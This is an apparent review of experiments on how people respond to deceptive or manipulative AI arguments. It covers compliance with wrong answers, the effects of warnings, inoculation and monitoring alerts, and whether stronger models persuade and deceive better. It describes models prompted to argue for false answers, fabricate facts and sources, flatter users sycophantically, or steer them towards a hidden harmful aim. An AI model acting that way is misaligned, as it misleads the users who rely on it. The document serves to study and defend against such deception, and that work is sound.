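In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that individual compliance rates among people who chatted with Claude ranged from 10% to 100%. These rates count compliance whether Claude argued for a right or a wrong answer, so they don't measure resistance to deception. Someone who ignored Claude and got every question right would still have complied about half the time, because Claude argued for the right answer on about half the questions. Someone who complied only 10% of the time almost certainly rejected several right answers.

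Compliance on wrong answers alone averaged 45.7%, with a standard deviation of 31.7 points. Much of this spread is due to chance, because each person heard only about five arguments for wrong answers. If everyone had been equally likely to give in, the standard deviation would still have been about 24 points. Removing that chance variation leaves a standard deviation of about 21 points in people's underlying rates (31.7² − 24² ≈ 21²). On that estimate, a fairly resistant person, one standard deviation below the average, would accept about one wrong answer in four, and a fairly compliant person, one above, would accept about two in three. Some of this difference comes from knowledge, since someone who already knows that Munch painted *The Scream* doesn't need a general ability to resist persuasion.

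### Cognitive reflection

The cognitive reflection test measures whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. In its best-known item, people work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but that would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The arithmetic is easy, so the item mainly tests whether people check their first answer.

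Earlier research found that people who do well on the cognitive reflection test are better at spotting false news. After the headline task, Danry and colleagues gave participants three items from an extended version of the test to see whether the more reflective among them had been harder to mislead. They found that higher scores gave no significant protection against false labels, with or without an explanation (p-values from 0.15 to 0.20).

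They suggest that people may defer to a system presented as a fact-checker, or that reflection doesn't help because the explanations contain new facts. The second idea is plausible, because a deceptive explanation can assert a specific false fact that a reader who doesn't know the subject can't detect by thinking harder. By contrast, the bat-and-ball problem contains everything needed to catch the mistake, and an absurd headline is often recognizable as false.

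The null result is weak evidence, though. A three-item test allows only four possible scores, and such a coarse measure makes a real relationship look smaller than it is. The largest estimate, for true headlines, was 0.25 rating points of protection per standard deviation of test score. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.59. In the corrected regression, a deceptive explanation has an extra effect of about 0.40 points on true headlines. That is inside the interval, so the data can't rule out protection as large as that effect. The data support only the claim in the abstract of Danry and colleagues' preprint that reflection and trust "do not necessarily protect individuals".

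The contrast with earlier research also comes from comparing separate experiments, which used different headlines and participants. A direct test would check whether reflection predicted people's ratings before the AI's feedback and stopped predicting them afterwards.

### Trust in AI and self-rated knowledge

Danry and colleagues also measured trust, using six questions about how able, well-meaning and honest participants thought the AI was. Trust clearly predicted how much a label without an explanation swayed people. For each standard deviation increase in trust, a wrong label raised belief in false headlines by an additional 0.38 points. The published figure for true headlines is −0.64, but it probably needs the same correction as the main regression. Adding 0.38 would make it −0.26.

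These figures compare wrong labels with correct ones, so a trusting person might show a larger gap because wrong labels misled them more, correct labels helped them more, or both. Distrust may therefore make people less likely to accept any label, so that they accept fewer errors but also benefit less from good advice.

Trust didn't detectably change how much a deceptive explanation swayed people beyond the effect of its label (−0.01 for false headlines and −0.11 for true ones). The reported p-values, 0.59 and 0.79, may be in the wrong order, since they imply that one estimate was more than ten times as uncertain as the other. In either order, neither estimate is close to significant. Distrust may still help against deceptive explanations, because every explanation came with a label, the label caused most of the damage, and distrustful people were less swayed by it.

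Participants answered the trust questions after all 20 headlines, about half of which had come with false feedback. Anyone who noticed the errors had good reason to report low trust. Low trust may therefore be a result of noticing false feedback as well as a cause.

People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation, by 0.18 points per standard deviation of self-rated knowledge (p = 0.02). When headlines came with labels but no explanations, higher self-rated knowledge was associated with more accurate ratings if the labels were correct and made no detectable difference if they were wrong. Danry and colleagues suggest that people who think they know a subject are overconfident in their ability to judge what the AI tells them.

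The result may instead reflect the order of the questions. Participants rated their knowledge of each topic after reading the AI's feedback on it, and a detailed explanation can make readers feel well informed. Those who found a false explanation most convincing may therefore have reported both more belief and more knowledge.

The finding could also be due to chance. Danry and colleagues tested whether three traits changed the explanation's added effect, separately for true and false headlines, which makes six tests. If no trait had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 26%, assuming the tests were independent. If they ran the same tests on the trivia half, the chance would be about 46%. A standard correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. The finding is a reasonable hypothesis for a new study with an objective test of knowledge,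 which Danry and colleagues recommend.

### Careful thinking and confidence

In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues gave undergraduates a longer questionnaire that measures susceptibility to persuasion on ten subscales. Need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, predicted resistance most reliably. Students one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 percentage points less likely to end up with the answer the model's arguments supported. After correction for the number of subscales, the relationship was significant for change in confidence (p = 0.009) and just missed significance for the answer itself (p = 0.054).

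The effect is small. Students one standard deviation above the average and those one below it would differ by about eight points. The analysis also combined true and false arguments, so these students may have been harder to persuade in general. That would help them against a deceptive advisor but make them less likely to accept good advice from an honest one.

Students who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability were no harder to talk out of their answers, and in probability they were slightly easier (p = 0.036). Their ratings did reflect some knowledge, since they were more accurate on questions in those subjects at the start.

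Confidence in the particular answer mattered much more, mostly when the answer was right. Jones and colleagues estimated how often a model would win over someone who disagreed with it:

| Starting answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

As in the quiz, people who are confidently right probably know something they can check the argument against. But even people who were 90% sure of a right answer would usually have given it up. Confidence was also a poor sign of being right on these difficult questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

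### Age, education and AI literacy

Fan and colleagues found that younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI were the most vulnerable to persuasive explanations for wrong answers. Older and highly educated participants were more sceptical and relied more on their own knowledge. But in the conspiracy-theory conversations described earlier, age didn't predict how much people's beliefs changed.

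The studies may disagree because they measured different outcomes. Fan and colleagues measured trust rather than belief, and someone who trusts AI in general will tend to give any AI explanation a high score. The study also divided only a little over 200 participants by age and education, so its estimates of the differences between groups are probably imprecise.

People who rate their own AI literacy highly don't appear to be better protected. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with chatbots that varied in warmth and in how much they adapted to the user's context, people who claimed more AI literacy relied on the AI more, even though they trusted its competence less. The researchers point out that in earlier studies that tested literacy objectively, people with lower literacy were more receptive to AI. Self-ratings may partly measure confidence, and the knowledge ratings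 in the headline experiment may have the same problem.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports on a training exercise in which people play the part of a language model. Neither self-reported AI literacy (p = 0.72) nor trust in AI (p = 0.62) predicted how much an AI persuaded the participants. Distrust was associated with resistance to bare labels and with lower trust in wrong explanations, but not with resistance in this study, so the evidence on distrust is mixed.

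### Learning to discount a persuader

People can also become more resistant during a session. Liu and colleagues found that compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question of the ten-question quiz. If the decline was steady, it fell from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the last.

The last two columns of the table come from a separate analysis of people who held out against a persuader, meaning they were still at least 80% confident in the right answer after the persuader had argued for the wrong one. These columns show compliance before and after people held out, for right and wrong answers combined.

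| Persuader | Change per question, wrong answers | Change per question, right answers | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −1.58 points | −0.45 points | 72.6% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek | −1.29 points | −0.43 points | 67.0% | 57.4% |
| Paid humans | −0.03 points | +0.24 points | 60.0% | 59.1% |

Compliance with the models' wrong answers fell by statistically significant amounts, but none of the changes for right answers is significant. If people had simply begun to ignore Claude, their compliance would have fallen by 16 to 18 points for both kinds of answer, towards 70% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones, the rates at which people chose such answers on their own. The steeper fall for wrong answers suggests that people became better at telling Claude's bad advice from its good advice. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the gap between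 Claude's two slopes is only about twice its standard error, but DeepSeek's results have the same pattern.

The before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret because the people who hold out are probably more sceptical or better informed to begin with. Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount the model once they had caught it arguing for something false, but the same pattern could appear without any learning. Suppose half the quiz takers comply 80% of the time throughout, the other half comply 50% of the time, and only the second half ever hold out. Most of the "before" answers would come from the first half and all the "after" answers from the second, so compliance would seem to drop sharply although nobody had learned anything.

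The same selection should have affected people who chatted with human persuaders, but their compliance barely changed, so selection is less likely to explain the whole fall. It could still explain part of it, because resisting Claude may be a better sign of scepticism than resisting a human who wrote about 14 words. Researchers could settle this by randomly choosing which quiz takers hear an easily caught lie on the first question, then comparing everyone's later answers.

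Jones and colleagues found that participants did not learn over five conversations unless they saw the correct answers. The choice of questions may explain why. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions that each participant had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong, so participants couldn't tell from a disagreement with the model who was mistaken. In the quiz, people working alone were right about 70% of the time, so someone who felt sure and heard the persuader argue the opposite could more safely conclude that the persuader was wrong.

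Even when shown the correct answers, people only partly discounted bad advice. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model was always wrong, yet participants who disagreed with it adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. On the fifth question, which people had felt unsure about, 61% followed the model, although they later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They also couldn't tell why it had been wrong, and on average thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely.

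People seem to hold past mistakes against an AI more than against a person. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and revealed the answers, a model that had been right four times out of four persuaded people on 90% of final questions, and one that had been right half the time persuaded them on 55%. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. Or the human advisors may have explained even their right answers too poorly to gain trust from them. The model's success rate also had further to fall, since it won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and human advisors won half.

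These researchers all measured how reflective, trusting or confident people were rather than assigning those traits, so their results can help identify who resists but can't show why. Someone who enjoys effortful thinking may also read more carefully or have had more schooling, and either could be what protects them. Quiz takers likewise decided for themselves whether to resist Claude. To find out whether distrust or careful thinking protects people, researchers have to encourage it in randomly chosen participants, for example by warning them.

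## Trials of warnings, questions and critical-thinking prompts

Researchers have tried to protect people from misleading AI with short warnings, lessons, questions and tools that comment on a chatbot's replies. These defences try to change how people handle the advice, unlike adding a second advisor or imposing a truth constraint, which changes the advice itself. A useful defence makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject right answers to the same degree. If it does both equally, it has only made them more sceptical of all answers.

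Suppose a judge accepts 85% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. After reading a warning, the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones. False acceptance has fallen by 19 points, but only because the judge has become stricter. Discernment, measured by d′, is about 1.2 both before and after.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | Accuracy if 80% are right |
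|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 85% | 45% | 1.16 | 70% | 79% |
| Stricter | 70% | 26% | 1.17 | 72% | 71% |
| More discerning | 85% | 26% | 1.68 | 80% | 83% |

The stricter judge does slightly better when the assistant is right half the time, but eight points worse when it is right 80% of the time. The more discerning judge does better in both cases. Most trials of defences show people only wrong answers, so they can't distinguish the last two rows, in which false acceptance falls equally, from 45% to 26%.

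### Warnings

The best result for warnings comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a preprint reporting two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their view on a political topic, exchanged at least three messages with a model trying to change it, and then gave their view again. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5.

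Randomly chosen participants read a short notice before the conversation. It said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The notice cut attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). The reduction didn't differ detectably between topics or between fact-based and emotional appeals.

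When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results on the original 100-point scale, the warnings reduced attitude change by about 2.1 points, a modest amount. People who got no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. The calculations behind those two fractions weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3). Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. The model usually argued against people's initial position, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time. A warning can't prevent that drift, so the warnings may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these figures imply.

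In the second experiment, a third group read the same notice plus a sentence on which side the model would argue for. The extra sentence had no detectable effect. The general notice reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, each with a margin of error of more than three points. One likely reason is that people can tell which side a model is arguing for after a message or two.

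Both experiments concerned political attitudes, and Orchinik and Rand point out that the issues usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. The experiments therefore can't show whether warned people became better at rejecting false claims. No group read the notice before talking to a model that was trying to help. General trust in generative AI didn't fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the effect was targeted. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still discount good arguments in the conversation they are having.

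A warning that weakened the influence of both right and wrong advice would protect people from occasional deception but could considerably reduce their overall accuracy. In the quiz described earlier, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. If a warning halved both effects and the assistant was right 90% of the time, the average gain from consulting it would fall from about 9.5 points to 4.7.

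Other warnings have changed people's opinion of a chatbot more than its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always treated their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Another, which warned that the chatbot might validate people even when they were wrong, lowered participants' trust in it and made it seem less objective.

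People who saw that warning were still about as convinced that they had been in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship. A small benefit is possible, since the interval for how right people felt includes a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Flattery also differs from an argument for a false claim. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it works partly by making people feel understood, which the labels didn't change.

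### Prompts to think critically

An obvious defence is to tell people to think critically about what the AI says. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving the instruction to randomly chosen judges before they read deceptive AI arguments. The closest experiments use AI advice that is wrong but not deliberately deceptive.

In a trial reported by TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people sort images of geometric shapes with advice from an AI, deliberately making the advice worse as the session went on. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse. This can happen because extra suspicion makes people reject good advice too, as the stricter judge in the table does. But the task involved no persuasive argument, so people had no reasoning to examine.

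Paying people to be accurate is another way to encourage careful thought. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that usually gave wrong answers. People working without AI got 27% of the questions right, while people with access to the model got 9% right. Paying people who had access raised their accuracy to 16%. It also raised their willingness to admit that they didn't know from 3% to 8%, still far below the 44% among people working alone.

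Because the model was nearly always wrong, these figures show only the benefit of ignoring it, not whether paid participants would also have ignored a model that was usually right.

### Questions in place of explanations

An AI system can also ask a question instead of giving a verdict and reasons. In the Great Wall example, the system could explain that a long structure isn't necessarily visible from the Moon, or it could ask whether a structure that is long but only a few metres wide must be visible from there and leave the reader to work it out.

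Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, before their large experiment on deceptive headlines. People judged socially divisive statements with an AI's explanation, with a question from the AI, or with no help (described in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, 2024). According to MIT Media Lab's project summary, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the study had 210 participants, and questions helped them judge logically invalid statements more accurately than explanations or no feedback did. Questions also made people want more information before they decided.

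That is encouraging, but the AI in this experiment was meant to help people, so the result doesn't show that questions protect them from an AI that is trying to mislead them. In addition, the gain was on invalid statements, and people who simply rejected more statements would also do better on those.

A deceptive system could also ask questions, such as "If the Wall is longer than any city, and astronauts can see cities, why wouldn't they see the Wall?" This question contains no false statement about the Wall, but it leads readers towards the wrong answer. Readers who work out that answer themselves may believe it more firmly than readers who are told it. A fair test would have the same model ask honest questions about some claims and misleading ones about others.

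Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation, or delays the recommendation. The best-known test is a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that forcing reduces uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations do, at least when people make a single decision. It also cites a study of 373 participants in which three forms of forcing didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This was particularly true of participants with a low need for cognition. Need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought, predicted resistance in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

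In many deception experiments, people already give their own answer before seeing the AI's argument. They did so in both the headline study and Jones and colleagues' experiments, and deceptive arguments still swayed them. These experiments had no group that skipped the first answer, so answering first may have reduced the effect, but it didn't prevent it.

### Practice on weakened examples

Inoculation is named after vaccination. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who proposed in 1961 that people who have met a weak version of an argument are better prepared for the strong one. His method first makes people realise that someone could change their mind, which gives them a motive to defend their view. It then shows them a weakened attack and how to answer it, so they have counterarguments ready. Giving people only more reasons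 for what they already believe protects them less.

Researchers now use the same method against online misinformation, where it is often called "prebunking". They usually teach people to recognise a misleading technique rather than a particular argument. For example, people might see an obvious false choice between two options, learn why it misleads, and later spot the technique in a headline on a different subject. One project showed 90-second videos of this kind to about 5.4 million YouTube users for about five cents per view. People who watched them were better at identifying manipulative content afterwards.

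In five studies with 7,286 people, Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. People improved at that only when the researchers combined inoculation with a reminder to think about accuracy. A true report of an earthquake can be as emotional as an invented one, so readers who learn to distrust emotional language gain little unless they also ask whether the report is true.

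The same problem is likely to arise with AI explanations. In the detective-story debates described earlier, persuasive techniques helped whichever side used them, right or wrong. A judge trained to recognise jargon or flawed reasoning would therefore sometimes reject a correct answer because of how the model defended it. A reminder about accuracy might prevent some of those errors, but researchers have not yet tested the training and the reminder together on deceptive AI arguments.

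Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 people, in which inoculation did improve discernment without making people distrust everything. The five studies covered only emotional manipulation, so lessons on other tricks may work better. Nearly all of this research used fixed material such as headlines and posts, which doesn't change in response to a reader's objections.

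Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested prebunking with 150 people, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot. At fixed points, the chatbot used one of five manipulative tactics, such as flattery or bias towards a brand. In one case, it described a hotel warmly although a nearby one was cheaper and had better ratings. Before the tasks, one group read a briefing on the five tactics, and another read the briefing and wrote an example of a manipulative message.

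Neither group followed the manipulative suggestions significantly less often than the control group. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested advice about hotels and presentation topics, where choosing the promoted option often wasn't a factual mistake.

### Lessons about how models work

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025) tested a short AI-literacy text with high-school students. The students solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Some had first read the text, which explained how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text didn't reduce this share.

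This study also tested accurate recommendations, and students who had read the text became more likely to reject them, according to a University of Warwick summary. They still accepted about as many wrong ones, so their discernment probably got worse.

A longer lesson did better. In a study with 116 participants, Clerc and colleagues (2026) gave French students aged 13 to 15 a two-hour lesson with a practical part. In science tasks afterwards, the trained students solved more problems correctly and were more likely to ask a follow-up question when they needed one. They were also better at evaluating good AI answers, whereas the short text had the opposite effect. But the lesson taught students to work with ordinary AI output, and nobody tried to deceive them.

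The role-playing exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM* is more active. Participants play a model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and choose which of two replies would earn the higher reward. Along the way they write persuasive messages and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money from them without naming a cause, and one recommended hotels while promoting certain "featured" ones. People who had done the exercise had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot asked or recommended (p = 0.045). The drop in the share of people persuaded is smaller than 42%. If the chatbots had persuaded half the control group, 42% lower odds would mean they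 persuaded about 37% of the trained group.

The training also seems to have reduced the influence of legitimate requests, though the charity chatbot is only a rough test of this. Trained people were less likely than the control group to donate to the charity, and also less likely to give money to the chatbot without a cause. Among people who paid, the trained group gave more to the charity than the control group ($72 against $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 against $61). The researchers interpreted this as a sign that trained people responded differently to ethical and malicious requests.

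That reading is possible, but the payment figures compare only people who had already decided to pay, and the training may have changed who those people were. Giving to charity also isn't right or wrong in the way that an answer to a factual question is. The experiment therefore shows that the exercise made people harder to persuade, but it provides weak evidence that the exercise made them more selective.

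### Checking a claim

Checking an AI's claims can improve discernment in a way that a general warning can't, because a warning applies equally to everything the AI says, while a check can have different results for true and false claims. But people may not make the effort to check.

The experiment by Liao and Sundar mentioned earlier also tested a warning and a button for checking answers. McVerry reports that 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant, which gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button to check the answer, which was optional in one version and compulsory in another. The rest had no way to check.

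The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to verify. Nearly half of those given the option did so, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

People who chose to press the optional button may have been more sceptical to begin with, which could explain part of the difference between them and the others. The compulsory version is therefore the better test. Because the chatbot was always wrong, the experiment shows how far trust falls after a check exposes an error, but not how much a check would help people who doubted a correct answer.

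Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the explanation was easier than doing the task. Deceptive explanations are often hard to check, whether or not they were designed to be. For example, someone told that a monastery registry in Erfurt lists "Brother Luther" would find it much harder to inspect the registry than to look up Luther's name.

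Some of Jones and colleagues' participants received feedback on past answers, the only aid in these studies that clearly increased reliance when it was warranted and reduced it when it wasn't. In practice, though, people usually consult an AI because they don't have the correct answer, and the same feedback would lead them to trust a model that was honest until an important question came up.

### Alerts during a conversation

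AI Watchdog, built by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, uses a second AI model to monitor a conversation with a chatbot. When the model detects one of the five tactics, an animated dog beside the chat barks. In the control group, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. People who could dismiss the alerts followed 53.7%, a statistically significant fall. Those who had to write a reply to each alert before continuing followed 63.0%, which wasn't clearly different from either of the other groups.

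The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best because it forces people to think, but it may have become a chore. The groups were too small to be sure. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, yet 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The alert changed what people chose but didn't lead them to report more manipulation.

AI Watchdog measured people's choices but not their beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs in an experiment where 488 people asked for advice from a model with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who wanted help with money towards risky decisions. After the model's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, manipulative replies in their chats carried a small tag. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative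 phrase, named the tactic and gave the model's likely motive.

People's belief moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the model's aim without these alerts and 3.3 points with them. The difference of about 12 points (95% interval 8 to 16) is much larger than the effect of the political warning and larger than that of most of the defences above. The alerts also reduced people's trust in the model's intentions and made its advice seem more biased.

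Even so, people in the group with alerts confronted the model about its motives in fewer than one in 20 of their 1,927 messages, and about 40% of the messages offered no resistance. When they did resist, they more often argued with the content of the advice or asked for something more specific. People who went along with the model more often also moved further towards its aim, but the researchers didn't assign people's responses, so those who were less convinced may have argued more.

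It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the detailed tags, because the general notice alone might have produced some of it. People who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulative may also report less change because they think they should. Both groups talked to a manipulative model, so the experiment doesn't show how the alerts would affect people's responses to honest advice.

The alerts were also unrealistically accurate. The manipulating model planned each reply by choosing a tactic, and the interface took its tags from that plan. A real tool would have to identify tactics from the text alone. When Smith and colleagues tried to do this, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other (κ of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and an AI classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

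Human coders in the AI Watchdog study agreed much better (0.78), probably because its tactics were blatant, such as a chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread. Smith and colleagues had deliberately made their model subtler. A tool that can't tell subtle manipulation from ordinary advice will also tag honest replies, and people who believe those tags will reject good advice along with bad.

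## Whether stronger models deceive better

A clean test would give several models, from weak to strong, the same questions and instructions, and assign people to the models at random. Each model would argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, and a control group would answer without help. Researchers could then measure each model's effect on accuracy against the control group's score.

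Stronger models deceive better if their arguments for wrong answers lower people's accuracy by more. Studies should also measure how much honest arguments raise accuracy, because if both effects grow together, stronger models may just be more persuasive in general. The questions should be ones that people get right about half the time. Researchers would also have to count refusals separately, since a model that refuses to deceive may still be able to.

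None of the experiments on false claims fully tests whether stronger models deceive people better. Ajwani and colleagues found that GPT-4's defences of wrong answers swayed readers more than those of the older GPT-3.5, but the ratings were noisy and neither model defended right answers. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, the three models that complied with instructions to promote conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-4o in the first experiment. This is the best sign so far that newer models promote falsehoods more effectively, but it compares separately recruited groups of people. *Among Them* (2025) tested eight models in a deception game based on the video game *Among Us* and found that larger models had no advantage, but the models played only against each other, not against people.

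Larger studies test models of different strengths on people, but they measure changes of opinion on political issues that have no right answer.

### Anthropic's comparison of model generations

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared five of its models from three generations. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated the claim again. The 56 claims covered 28 emerging issues, such as the regulation of emotional AI companions, on which the researchers expected people to have few firm views. The study had 3,832 participants, and three people rated each argument.

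Each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last, among both the small, fast ones and the larger ones. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable, did about as well as human writers, who were ordinary participants competing for a bonus. Most readers either kept their rating or raised it by only one point.

Each model wrote under four prompts. The "Deceptive" prompt, which let the model make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources, was the most persuasive overall. This shows that invented evidence can persuade, at least when readers can't check it. But the claims were opinions, so the model was inventing support for positions that were neither true nor false. The published trend across model generations averages all four prompts, so it doesn't show whether newer models deceive better.

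In "Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models", the only false claims were in the control condition, where Claude 2 argued against indisputable facts such as the freezing point of water. People hardly changed their minds. Because the control used one model and facts that everybody knows, it can't show whether a stronger model would have been more persuasive, or how people would respond to false claims about less familiar facts.

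### Scale, post-training and prompting

A new model may differ from the old one in size or in training, and comparing generations can't separate the effects of the two. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) found that making models still larger would make single written messages only slightly more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied this question in conversations, in their 2025 experiments with 76,977 British adults. To isolate the effect of size, they took open models of very different sizes and gave them identical post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. They also tested commercial models, whose developers use undisclosed post-training methods. The table shows how much each change added to the average shift in opinion.

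| Change | Added shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) |
| Ten times the training compute, commercial models only | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.9) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (not significant) |
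| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) |

Size helped, but post-training and prompting could help more. The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size, yet the gap between them was larger than the 3.2-point gain Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

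The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each draft reply would shift opinion, then used it to pick the best one. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If the same method works for false claims, someone who wants to mislead people doesn't need the strongest model.

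One group in the 2025 study came closer to deception, because the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. This didn't make the model significantly more persuasive than the ordinary prompt for facts and evidence did (a change of −0.7 points, p = 0.16). However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the model barely followed it.

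This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's, because the two studies made different comparisons. Anthropic compared fabrication with three other prompts, some of which asked for rhetoric or logic rather than evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with a prompt that already produced a lot of evidence, so fabrication had less to add.

### Newer models on the same issues

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) come closer to a clean test in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They randomly assigned people to different models, which all argued about the same two American policies, a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants, and the second, in November, had 6,157. Nearly every model argued as instructed in every conversation.

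The two experiments' raw results aren't comparable because the models always argued for the same side of each issue in August, but always argued against the participant's view in November. Both experiments included Grok 4, so it can serve as a baseline. The table, calculated from the published averages, shows how many more percentage points each model moved support for or against the minimum wage than Grok 4 did.

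| Developer | August model | Lead over Grok 4 | November model | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −1.0 | GPT-5 | 3.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | Gemini 3 | 2.9 |

Later models from all three developers had larger leads, and the same holds for the tuition question. Each lead has a standard error of up to about two points, so no single row is strong evidence, but together the rows suggest that newer models are somewhat more persuasive.

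But more capable models aren't always more persuasive. Grok 4 was the weakest persuader in November and close to the weakest in August, even though xAI had reported that it scored about twice as high on a hard academic exam as a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier.

The ranking also depended on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues only told the models to persuade, GPT-5 did best in November, moving 20.4% of people to its side. When they used Hackenburg and colleagues' prompt for facts and evidence, GPT-5 did worst, at 11.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 17.4% to 20.3%. A fair comparison would therefore need several prompts, or the best prompt for each model, because a single prompt may suit some models better than others.

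### Comparison with expert persuaders

A 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues compared recent models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a human or an AI, without being told which. The table compares the persuaders' effects with those of a neutral conversation.

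| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

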